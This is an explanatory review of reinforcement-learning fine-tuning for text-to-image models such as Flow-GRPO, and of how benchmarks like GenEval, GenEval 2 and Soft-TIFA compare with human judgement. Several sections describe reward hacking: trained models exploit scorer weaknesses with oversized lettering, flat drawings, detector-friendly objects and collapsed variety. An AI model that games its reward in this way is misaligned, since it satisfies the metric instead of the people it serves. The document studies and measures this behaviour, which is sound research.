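Liu and colleagues also cut the number of sampling steps for each image during training from 40 to 10, which made training over four times faster without lowering the final reward. Images made this way have blurred details and shifted colours, but training depends only on how the images in a group compare with each other, and they all have the same flaws. After training, the model goes back to the deterministic sampler and 40 steps.

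### Comparing images within a group

Flow-GRPO makes 24 images for each prompt and compares their rewards. Suppose instead that a group had only four images, the prompt asked for four giraffes, and the images showed four, five, two and seven. The softened counting rule would give them rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, with an average of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.28.

| Giraffes in the image | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
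|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.375 | +1.34 |
| 5 | 0.75 | +0.125 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.45 |
| 7 | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1.34 |

The update raises the probability of every step that led to the first two images and lowers it for the other two. It reinforces the picture of five giraffes, even though the count is wrong, because most of the group did worse. If the other three images had been correct, the same picture would have had an advantage of −1.73. The method limits how far each step's probability can usefully move in one update, so that a single group doesn't change the model too much.

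Dividing by the standard deviation would give four images with PickScores of 22.03, 22.02, 22.01 and 22.00 the same advantages as the giraffes. On PickScore's training scale, a gap of 0.03 means a person would choose the higher-scoring image about 51% of the time. The update is therefore as strong for a difference that almost nobody would notice as for three extra giraffes. This probably makes overfitting to a preference scorer more likely late in training, when the images in a group score about the same.

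### Training with and without the KL penalty

In Flow-GRPO, the KL penalty at each step is a weight times the squared difference between the directions that the trained and original models predict. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on GenEval, OCR accuracy and PickScore, with and without the penalty. They set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04 for GenEval and OCR accuracy and to 0.01 for PickScore.

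The table's third column gives the score each model was trained to raise, before and after training, measured on that task's own test prompts. The other scores are measured on DrawBench prompts.

| Trained on | KL penalty | Trained score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
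| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| OCR accuracy | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| OCR accuracy | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

The two models trained on GenEval both score 0.95 on it, but they differ in every other column. Without the penalty, all five DrawBench scores fell, and ImageReward roughly halved. PickScore fell by 1.18. If that figure is on the training scale, people would be expected to choose the original model's image 76% of the time.

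With the penalty, ImageReward and UnifiedReward rose above their starting values. This may be because both take the prompt into account, and DrawBench includes prompts about counts, colours and positions, which the model had learned to follow better. The aesthetic score still fell slightly, from 5.39 to 5.25.

Training on OCR accuracy shows the same pattern with smaller losses.

With PickScore as the reward, by contrast, all the quality and preference scores went up even without the penalty. But Liu and colleagues found that the model trained without it had converged on a single style and produced nearly identical pictures from different starting noise. A reader with only this table would miss that, and might conclude that PickScore is a safe reward and that the penalty is unnecessary.

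### Why the failures look different

The rules behind GenEval and OCR accuracy don't check image quality, but PickScore responds to how an image looks. It also overlaps with the scores used as checks because, like PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward learned from human preferences and the aesthetic predictor uses CLIP. A rise in all of them is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. DeQA, which is more independent, rose only slightly.

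None of the scores in the table can detect a loss of variety, because each is computed one image at a time and then averaged. A model that makes one excellent portrait 24 times gets the same average as a model that makes 24 different portraits of equal quality.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain why training on individual scores reduces variety. Suppose a model can answer a prompt in several styles. Style k makes up a share w_k of its images and earns an average reward r_k. In their simplified model, training changes the shares according to

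dw_k/dt = w_k · (r_k − average reward over all styles).

Styles that score above average make up a growing share of the model's images, and the rest shrink. The ratio between two styles' shares grows exponentially at a rate equal to the gap in their rewards, so even a tiny lasting gap eventually leaves only one style. For the prompt "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute", the trained model produced nearly the same face and viewpoint each time. GenEval's rules put less pressure on the model to favor one style, because any two images that meet the prompt get equal rewards, however different they look.

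The KL penalty changes where this process ends. As He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, set out, the ideal result of training with the penalty is

new probability of an image ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β).

If two images start out equally likely and their rewards differ by β, the one with the higher reward ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. If their rewards differ by 3β, it ends up 20 times as likely. A style with lower rewards therefore becomes rarer but doesn't disappear. These figures don't transfer directly to Flow-GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, but they show how the penalty can preserve variety without measuring it.

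Liu and colleagues showed the loss of diversity only through example images. *DiverseGRPO* measured diversity with DreamSim, a network that estimates how different two images look to a person. After Flow-GRPO training on PickScore without the penalty, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had an average DreamSim distance of 0.128. A version trained with DiverseGRPO's method reached 0.152 with almost the same PickScore. For FLUX.1-dev, the distances were 0.138 and 0.158. These results show that some of the loss is avoidable, but not how large it was in total, because the comparison leaves out the untrained models.

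The method adds a bonus for unusual images. A program sorts the images for a prompt into clusters by appearance, and each image receives a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of its cluster. If 20 of 24 portraits face forward and four are in profile, the square root is 1.10 for the forward-facing ones and 2.45 for the profiles. The model can then keep generating rare views even if PickScore rates them slightly lower.

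The other half of the method moves the penalty to the early denoising steps. *DiverseGRPO* reports that about 66% of the change in diversity happened in the first third of the steps, where the overall composition forms. The ordinary KL penalty is weakest there. With Flow-GRPO's noise setting, its weight is proportional to (1 − t)/t for steps of equal length. The same difference in predicted direction is therefore penalized 81 times as heavily at t = 0.1, near the end, as at t = 0.9, near the beginning. *DiverseGRPO* removes this weighting and applies the penalty only to the first four steps.

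This may also help explain why the KL penalty did poorly in Clark and colleagues' comparison of safeguards. They computed it only at the last denoising step, where it could do little to preserve the composition, so their result is weak evidence against the version in Flow-GRPO, which covers every step. *DiverseGRPO* doesn't show that its method beats that version, because it left the KL penalty out of its Flow-GRPO baseline to avoid slowing down training.

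### What the penalty costs

The DDPO researchers had suggested, based on work with language models, that a KL penalty might work no better than stopping training early. Liu and colleagues disagree, and the difference in quality between their two GenEval models supports their view. The table isn't conclusive by itself, because the unpenalised model may have kept deteriorating after it first reached 0.95, and an earlier saved version might have looked better.

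The penalty has drawbacks besides slowing training. He and colleagues point out that it keeps pulling the model toward the original, which is usually worse at the task, and that this pull can outweigh the reward as the model improves. The formula for the ideal result also shows that if the original model almost never makes a certain kind of image, that low probability limits how often the trained model makes it, even when the reward is high. He and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with a small network and an artificial reward with several separate peaks. A large penalty kept the reward from rising, and a small one let the model collapse onto a few of the peaks.

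Their own method applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images in each batch that the training reward ranks much higher than ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor do, on the theory that these scores are the least trustworthy. It also periodically replaces the original model with a recent copy of the trained one, so the penalty doesn't keep growing. The choice of images depends on the other two scorers being right when the reward is wrong, but they could easily make the same mistakes, for example in counting. Using them this way also makes them less useful as out-of-domain checks afterwards.

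Even with a well-chosen penalty, Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts.

### Evidence that the model learned to follow prompts

A GenEval score of 0.95 could mean that the model learned to count and place objects, or that it memorised the kinds of prompt in the test. Liu and colleagues generated their training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, including those that differed only in the order of the objects. Because the training and test prompts still shared the same templates and the same 80 kinds of object, the researchers ran three further tests.

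In the first experiment, a model trained on 60 kinds of object was tested on the other 20. Training raised its overall score from 0.64 to 0.90, its position score from 0.26 to 0.84 and its counting score from 0.53 to 0.86, so most of what it had learned about arranging objects carried over to new ones.

In the second test, the model had to draw five or six objects after training on two, three and four. The share of correct images rose from 0.13 to 0.48, a large improvement that can't come from memorising the training counts. But the model scored 0.95 on GenEval's ordinary counting prompts, so what it learned about counting was only partly general.

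Both tests appear to use GenEval's detector, Mask2Former, so they can't rule out that the model learned to draw objects in a way that Mask2Former detects more easily. The third test used T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with substantially different objects and relationships.

| T2I-CompBench++ category | Before training | After training on GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
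| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| 2D position | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| 3D position | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number of objects | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |

The gains largely match the skills covered in training. Of every 17 training prompts, 7 were about position and 5 about counting, and position in two dimensions improved far more than anything else on the new benchmark. Texture, for which GenEval has no rule, was the only category that got worse, though by just 0.01. Shape improved even though GenEval has no rule for it either, which suggests that training also helped somewhat with skills it didn't target.

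Together, these tests are good evidence that part of the rise in GenEval scores is real. They provide little evidence about how the pictures look. Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic scores to judge appearance, but other researchers later re-measured the trained models and ran user studies on their images.

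## Checking the scores against human judgement, 2025–2026

Most of the evidence so far about trained image models comes from checking one automatic score against others, which only helps if some of those scores match human judgements. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether they do and found that agreement depends heavily on what the prompt asks for and which model made the image.

### TIFA and VQAScore

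TIFA and VQAScore are two popular VQA-based metrics. TIFA, from 2023, uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions with known answers. A vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match. A prompt for three red mugs beside a sign might lead to four questions: how many mugs there are, what colour they are, whether there is a sign, and whether the mugs are beside it. For an image of two red mugs beside a sign, three of the four answers match, so the score is 0.75.

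VQAScore, from 2024, uses a single question. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, write it as

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this image show {prompt}?").

VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model gives to the answer "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes, so a doubtful yes scores lower than a confident one. TIFA shows which part of the prompt the image got wrong, but it misses any part that the language model didn't write a question about. VQAScore covers the whole prompt but doesn't show why a score is low.

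### Twelve metrics on eight kinds of prompt

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 metrics with human ratings of 2,400 generated images. The prompts, images and ratings came from T2I-CompBench++. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 generated some of the images, and four methods from 2022 and 2023, designed to make such models follow prompts more closely, generated the rest.

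The table shows the rank correlation between eight of the metrics and the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. DA Score and DSG are VQA-based, like TIFA and VQAScore. DA Score uses questions about each object and its attributes, and DSG uses questions drawn from a graph of the objects and relations in the prompt. HPS is the predecessor of HPSv2.

| Prompt tests | VQAScore | TIFA | DA Score | DSG | ImageReward | HPS | CLIPScore | Aesthetic |
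|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Shape | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Texture | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 2D position | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 3D position | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Other relations | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
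| Number of objects | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Several of these | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Six metrics come first in at least one row. VQA-based metrics lead in five rows, and preference scorers lead in the other three (shape, texture and other relations). TIFA is the best metric on counting, but its correlation on 3D position is less than half of DSG's.

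The exact ranking in each row is uncertain. If the images are spread evenly over the eight kinds of prompt, each row rests on 300 of them, and chance alone could move a correlation by nearly 0.1. The VQA-based metrics have some clear leads, such as DA Score on colour and VQAScore on prompts that combine several requirements. The preference scorers lead their three rows by 0.06 or less, which could be due to chance. VQAScore has the highest simple average over the eight rows, at 0.53, followed by ImageReward at 0.51. CLIPScore averages 0.34 and never comes first or second in a row.

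ImageReward's 0.48 on counting seems inconsistent with Su and colleagues' finding that it picks the right number little better than chance. The likely reason is that older models fail counting prompts in cruder ways. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws no recognisable birds, a scorer can lower its rating without counting.

The aesthetic predictor never exceeds 0.20, and CLIP-IQA, the study's other image-only metric, never exceeds 0.10. Neither uses the prompt, so a higher aesthetic score is almost no evidence that a model draws the right objects in the right places.

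Kasaei and colleagues also combined all 12 metrics in a linear model for each kind of prompt. Preference scorers and VQA-based metrics both contributed, so they seem to pick up partly different errors. The individual weights aren't very informative, though. PickScore's weight was +2.5 for colour and −2.8 for 3D position, a swing that can occur when the metrics overlap.

The VQA-based metrics also gave many of these images a score near 1, even though the generators were old. Scores that high make it hard to tell a good image from a better one, and this problem will get worse as image models improve.

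### GenEval falls behind the models

GenEval matched human annotators on 83% of images in 2023. To find out whether it still did, Kamath and colleagues had people judge the images that eight models produced for all 553 GenEval prompts. For six of the models, they repeated this using prompts that a language model had rewritten in more detail. Three people judged each image, giving 23,226 annotations, and the majority answer was used. The annotators judged separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so a correct image with malformed objects could still pass.

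The table gives the percentage of images that passed according to GenEval and according to people. The gap is the human percentage minus GenEval's, and rounding causes small differences between the listed gaps and the ones calculated from the table.

| Image model | People | GenEval | Gap | People, rewritten prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | – | – | – |
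| SDXL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

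For the two oldest models, GenEval scores are within about 3 points of human scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the GenEval score is 17.7 points too low, so Gemini ranks behind Qwen-Image and Bagel on GenEval but first in human judgement. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, where a fixed automatic judge gradually becomes less accurate as the images it scores change. They point out that papers often report GenEval gains of 2 or 3 points, far less than the error for Gemini.

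Some of the gap would have opened up even if GenEval had stayed exactly as accurate as before. Suppose a checker wrongly fails 15% of correct images and wrongly passes 15% of incorrect ones. For an image model that is right half the time, the errors cancel and the score is 50%, as it should be. For a model that is right 93% of the time, there are few incorrect images left to pass by mistake, so the score is

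0.93 × 0.85 + 0.07 × 0.15 = 0.80,

which is 13 points too low. The small gaps for the oldest models are therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, since GenEval can be wrong about many single images and still get the average right.

This arithmetic can't explain everything, however. People gave Qwen-Image and Gemini nearly the same score, but their gaps are 11.0 and 17.7 points. People also scored FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium similarly, but FLUX.1-dev's gap is almost twice as large. GenEval must misjudge some models' images more often than others'.

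With rewritten prompts, human judges passed between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini. GenEval's prompts are now so easy that they no longer separate such models, even when people judge the images. Rewriting the prompts raised FLUX.1-dev's human score by 22 points without changing the image model, so GenEval scores with rewriting shouldn't be compared with scores without it.

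### Why the detector misses correct objects

GenEval's object detector, Mask2Former, was trained on photographs from MS COCO, where objects tend to appear in typical settings. A dining table in COCO is usually photographed from above, with chairs or people around it. When Bagel drew a dining table differently, the detector labelled it a bench with a confidence of 0.86, and GenEval recorded the table as missing.

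In another example, the prompt asked for a toothbrush above a bus. Bagel drew this correctly, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. COCO's toothbrushes are mostly in bathrooms or in someone's hand. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the detector relied on the setting, because things in the sky above a COCO street are often birds. They think newer models' images are further from COCO because those models learn from much more data, some of it synthetic. These are explanations of single cases, and the study doesn't measure how often each kind of mistake happens.

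The position rule also causes errors. If a suitcase is correctly under a table, its bounding box overlaps the table's, so GenEval would probably fail the image.

A 2026 audit suggests that GenEval wrongly failed most of the images it rejected from a recent system. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) evaluates a system that turns a prompt into a list of checks, tests each image against the list, and then edits the image or starts again. GenEval failed 227 of the system's images. GPT-5.5, a language model that can read images, rated 190 of them as satisfying their prompts.

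| GenEval task | Images GenEval failed | Images GPT-5.5 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 3 | 3 |
| Two object | 16 | 16 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Colours | 41 | 29 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 |

If GPT-5.5 was right every time, EPIC's GenEval score would rise from 90% to about 98%. But the audit covered only failures, and any images that GenEval had wrongly passed would lower that score. GPT-5.5 may also be too lenient, since no person checked its answers. The colour results were the least one-sided. GPT-5.5 agreed with GenEval on 12 of the 41 colour failures, which suggests that some of those errors were real.

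### GPT-Image-2 and a tuned 2024 model

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the Boogu Team's report on its open-source image model, gives OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 a GenEval score of 0.89. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2024 model, scored 0.95 after Liu and colleagues trained it on GenEval. Mun and colleagues reached 0.964 with an even simpler method, in which the small model FLUX.2-Klein-9B made 32 images per prompt and a vision-language model chose one.

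The Boogu team plotted six recent models' GenEval scores against their ratings on LMArena, a website where people choose between images from anonymous models. GPT-Image-2 had the highest LMArena rating but ranked in the middle on GenEval. Among the team's own models, one version scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the stronger version it released scored 0.85. The team now reports GenEval only for comparison with older work.

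The team blames unrealistic prompts, scores close to the maximum and test prompts leaking into training data, but it doesn't show that leakage affected any particular score. A popularity rating also isn't a fair test of GenEval by itself, because people on LMArena choose images for their looks as well as their accuracy, and GenEval was never meant to measure looks. The team also has a reason to prefer other tests, because its own models rank in the middle of its GenEval table.

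The human study gives more reason to doubt the 0.95 than the popularity ratings do. People accepted 93% of Gemini's images, but GenEval gave that model 0.75. A model can therefore follow the prompt almost every time and still fall short of 0.95, because Mask2Former also has to find the objects in its images. Training on GenEval rewards both following the prompt and drawing objects that the detector recognises easily, so part of the tuned model's gain probably came from the latter.

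### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 prompts as a harder replacement for GenEval. The prompts keep its templates but use new words: 40 objects (only half from COCO); 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns); the numbers two to seven; six positions, including "in front of" and "behind"; and the verbs "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over".

The difficulty of a prompt depends on its number of atoms, where an atom is one object, attribute, number or relation. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven: four, white, bicycles, in front of, three, plastic and cows. There are 100 prompts for each length from three to ten atoms.

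People then marked each atom as right or wrong for half the prompts. An image passed only if all its atoms were right. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, with 35.8% of its images passing, even though 85.3% of its atoms were right. Most of that gap comes from requiring every atom to be right. If each atom had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of the images would pass, so a model can fail most of GenEval 2 without being very bad at any one thing.

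With the original prompts, Gemini drew the right objects 99% of the time and gave them the right attributes 91% of the time, but it got only 70% of numbers and 70% of positions right. Its share of fully correct images fell from 58% for prompts with three atoms to 4% for those with ten.

### Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with Soft-TIFA, which combines the separate questions of TIFA with the probabilities of VQAScore. Templates produce one question for each atom, or basic part, of the prompt, so no part is left out. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL assigns a probability to the correct answer to each question, and the image's score is an average of these probabilities.

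Soft-TIFA has two versions because there are two ways to take the average. Suppose the prompt is "three red mugs" and the image shows two red mugs. The model might give 0.02 to "three", 0.98 to "red" and 0.99 to the presence of mugs. The arithmetic mean is

(0.02 + 0.98 + 0.99) / 3 = 0.66,

which is close to the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean is

(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.99)^(1/3) = 0.27.

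One low probability pulls the geometric mean down much further, so Kamath and colleagues use it to estimate whether the whole prompt is right.

The test of both versions used AUROC, the chance that a metric gives a higher score to an image that people passed than to one that people failed. Guessing gets 50%. With Qwen3-VL answering the questions for all three metrics, the geometric version got 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%.

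For images made from the original prompts, the lead over VQAScore is only 94.2% to 93.5%. Most of the overall lead comes from images made from rewritten prompts, where VQAScore drops to 90.5%. With GPT-4o as the vision-language model, VQAScore leads by 91.2% to 90.6%, although both metrics do worse than with Qwen3-VL.

A metric with a high AUROC puts images in roughly the right order, but its scores can still be too high or too low. The table compares both versions of Soft-TIFA with the human results for the original prompts.

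| Image model | Atoms right, people | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | Whole prompts right, people | Soft-TIFA, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 45.3 | 50.1 | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 67.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 70.9 | 16.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 80.8 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 82.8 | 31.0 | 44.6 |

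The arithmetic version is close to the human figures, especially for newer models. The geometric version is too high for every model, and by 13.6 points for Gemini. The mug example shows one reason, since people would give that image 0 but its geometric mean is 0.27. The same mistake also lowers the score less in a longer prompt. A ten-atom image with one atom at 0.02 and nine at 0.99 has a geometric mean of 0.67. The excess is smaller when the vision-language model gives a wrong atom a probability of being correct that is very close to zero. In one example from the study, that probability was below one in ten million for each of two wrong counts, and the image scored 0.01.

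Soft-TIFA is weak at judging verbs. People judged that FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini got 65.0% of the verbs right on average, but Soft-TIFA scored them at 31.4. A model that gets better at drawing one animal chasing another could therefore see little improvement in its score.

Soft-TIFA may drift, as GenEval did. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three generations of Qwen's vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each generation agreed well with people about image models older than itself and less well about newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, possibly because a question about one atom is easier to answer when the image is unfamiliar, but Kamath and colleagues warn that it could still fall over a longer period. The experiment can't fully separate drift from difficulty, because newer image models may make subtler mistakes, which are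 harder for any judge to see.

### GenEval 2 scores in 2026

Later papers mostly report the geometric version of Soft-TIFA, whose scores shouldn't be compared with the 35.8% that people gave Qwen-Image. The table lists some scores from 2026 alongside two from the original study. RAISE is another system that checks and corrects its own images.

| System | Soft-TIFA, geometric |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 13.3 |
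| Qwen-Image-2512 | 32.6 |
| Qwen-Image (original study) | 33.8 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B | 34.2 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 42.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (original study) | 44.6 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B with RAISE | 52.2 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B with EPIC | 71.5 |

Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report the Qwen-Image-2512 and Qwen-Image-2.1 scores in *UniEvo-VL*, a paper on training image models with written criticism of their own pictures. They describe Qwen-Image-2.1 as the stronger model, so its score of 13.3 is surprising. The score rose to 40.4 after only 150 training updates, so the model may already have been able to draw the objects but been held back by something about the starting set-up.

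The scores for EPIC and RAISE measure a whole system rather than a single attempt by an image model. EPIC generated or edited an image 13.6 times per prompt on average. Its advantage also depends on the benchmark. Choosing the best of 32 images beat EPIC by 96.4% to 90.0% on the original GenEval, while EPIC beat the same method by 71.5 to 41.6 on GenEval 2. GenEval's mistakes may explain some of the reversal, but GenEval 2 also has longer prompts, for which fixing one error at a time is more useful than choosing from 32 images.

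People noticed a much smaller difference on ordinary prompts. Mun and colleagues had 25 volunteers compare images for the 200 DrawBench prompts without knowing which system made them. The volunteers preferred EPIC's images to FLUX.2-Klein-9B's first attempts 54.1% of the time for prompt fit and 51.3% for visual quality, counting ties as half. Neither result was statistically significant. DrawBench has fewer prompts with long lists of requirements than GenEval 2, so EPIC's gain on GenEval 2 may still be real, but this study doesn't confirm it.

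### How researchers validate newer judges

Newer benchmarks use vision-language models as judges and test them against people in different ways. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) compares the judge's individual answers with people's. Its 801 prompts include requests such as 23 dice that add up to 131. Asking a vision-language model directly whether an image meets that request is unreliable, so the model first draws a box around each die and reads its number. It then checks its boxes and tries again if they are wrong. Ordinary code counts the dice and adds the numbers.

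On 117 hard questions, the judge's answers matched the majority of three human annotators 68.4% of the time when it was asked directly. Using the boxes and other drawn lines raised this to 91.5%. Over all 365 questions in the human study, the full method agreed with people 95.3% of the time. That figure probably makes the judge look slightly better than it is, because image models fail most GenOlympiad tasks, so a judge that always answered "no" to the hard questions would also agree with people quite often.

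The method also drops a task if the judge can't place the boxes properly. This happens more often with weaker image models, so the scores of weak and strong models are based on somewhat different sets of tasks. The method also needs many queries to the vision-language model, about 60 per image.

In GenOlympiad, prompt fit and aesthetic scores ranked two models in opposite orders. GPT-6 Astra, which draws pictures by writing code for a web page, satisfied every requirement in 40.5% of tasks, compared with 14.9% for GPT-Image-2.5. GPT-Image-2.5 scored higher on aesthetics, with 5.51 to GPT-6 Astra's 4.61 on a scale from 0 to 10 judged by GPT-4.1.

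Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, test whether their automated judge ranks whole models as human experts do. The judge is a vision-language model trained on more than 130,000 images that art-school graduates had labelled, with at least three of them reviewing each image. It rates up to 56 features, such as anatomy and the accuracy of written text. Its overall ranking of 18 image models correlated with the senior experts' ranking at 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones.

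Those correlations show that the judge is useful for comparing models, but not that it scores single images accurately. ImageReward's correct ranking of six models in 2023 had the same limitation. Agreement with human judgement on single images matters more for training, because each image gets its own reward.

The two newest approaches also disagree about where a judge's training labels should come from. *Qwen-Image-Bench* objects to training judges on another model's verdicts, because the new judge would copy that model's biases. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) does this to avoid the cost of human labels. The team trained two small judges on 250,000 examples labelled by a much larger vision-language model, then compared them with human judgements on 11 benchmarks. They report better overall agreement than earlier judges. This is good evidence that copied labels can work,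 but the comparison would reveal a copied bias only if the human ratings happened to cover it. The training images also came from a fixed set of 36 image models, so the small judges could drift as GenEval did when newer models produce different-looking pictures.

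## What images look like when a score is pushed too far, 2026

A drop in DeQA or ImageReward suggests that a model's images have got worse, but doesn't show how. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares images from FLUX.1-dev before and after training on OCR accuracy and GenEval. In the same month, Hong and colleagues published a similar comparison for Janus-Pro, which they trained on a preference scorer and on two scores for prompt fit.

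### Giant lettering from training on OCR accuracy

Training FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO raised its OCR accuracy from 0.58 to 0.87 after 160 updates and 0.95 after 400. As the score rose, the lettering became bigger, bolder and straighter, and the rest of the scene lost detail. In one image, a giant banner entirely replaced a map.

OCR accuracy measures only characters, so the scene could disappear. The letters probably grew and straightened because of the OCR software's weaknesses. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the text is correct but so slanted that the software misread it, and the image scored 0.50. If the other 23 images in its Flow-GRPO group score 1.0, its advantage is −4.8, the lowest possible in a group of that size. A misspelled sign would get the same advantage, so training steers the model away from slanted text as strongly as from wrong text. Some versions of the scoring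 rule also penalise extra text, so place names on a map may lower the score.

*TextPecker* (2026) reports that OCR software and vision-language models often miss structural faults in rendered letters, such as a malformed stroke, so the reward treats a badly drawn letter as correct.

Other experiments produced the same kind of image. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on OCR accuracy without a KL penalty and saved images during training. Text covered more and more of the picture until the scene collapsed. For similar training, He and colleagues describe noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds. *GRPO-Guard* shares several authors with Flow-GRPO, so the evidence against Flow-GRPO doesn't come only from competitors.

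### Flat drawings from training on GenEval

Flow-GRPO raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.62 to 0.85 after 680 updates and to 0.89 after 920. At 0.85 the images had lost most of their detail. At 0.89 many looked almost like flat drawings, with plain backgrounds and objects out of proportion to each other.

GenEval doesn't score the background or the size of objects, so a plain backdrop or a cup as big as a bear doesn't lower the score and may make the objects easier to detect. An evenly coloured shape probably passes the colour check more easily than an object with shadows and highlights. These explanations fit the images, but Wang and colleagues didn't test them separately.

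The flatness is a little surprising, because Ghosh and colleagues had warned that GenEval's detector is less reliable on clip art. But training can still raise the score by settling on one flat style that the detector recognises, even if the detector misses others.

The detector's vocabulary can also change what a model draws. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) examines the public versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that Liu and colleagues had trained on GenEval. The original model draws a purple toy for the prompt "a purple bear". Many people would accept the toy, but the detector labels it a teddy bear, which is a separate class, so the image fails. The version trained with a KL penalty still draws the toy, while the version trained without one draws an animal and passes every time.

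That unpenalised version also gives every image the same pale background and makes nearly identical compositions from different starting noise. It does worse than the original model on some prompts, such as "a white sandwich", which it passed 3% of the time, compared with 28% for the original and 84% for the penalised version.

### What 21 people preferred

Wang and colleagues had 21 people look at 20 sets of images from the OCR task. Each set had four images for one prompt, one from the untrained model and three from trained ones. One of the trained models was trained with GDRO (group-level direct reward optimization), the method the paper proposes. People picked a winner for text accuracy, match with the prompt and general quality, or declared a tie between the three trained models. The table gives the percentage of votes.

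| Choice | OCR accuracy | Text accuracy | Match with prompt | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 1.9 | 26.7 | 33.1 |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5 | 33.1 | 33.8 |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 updates | 0.87 | 3.8 | 16.9 | 17.9 |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 updates | 0.95 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Tie between trained models | – | 82.6 | 13.8 | 7.1 |

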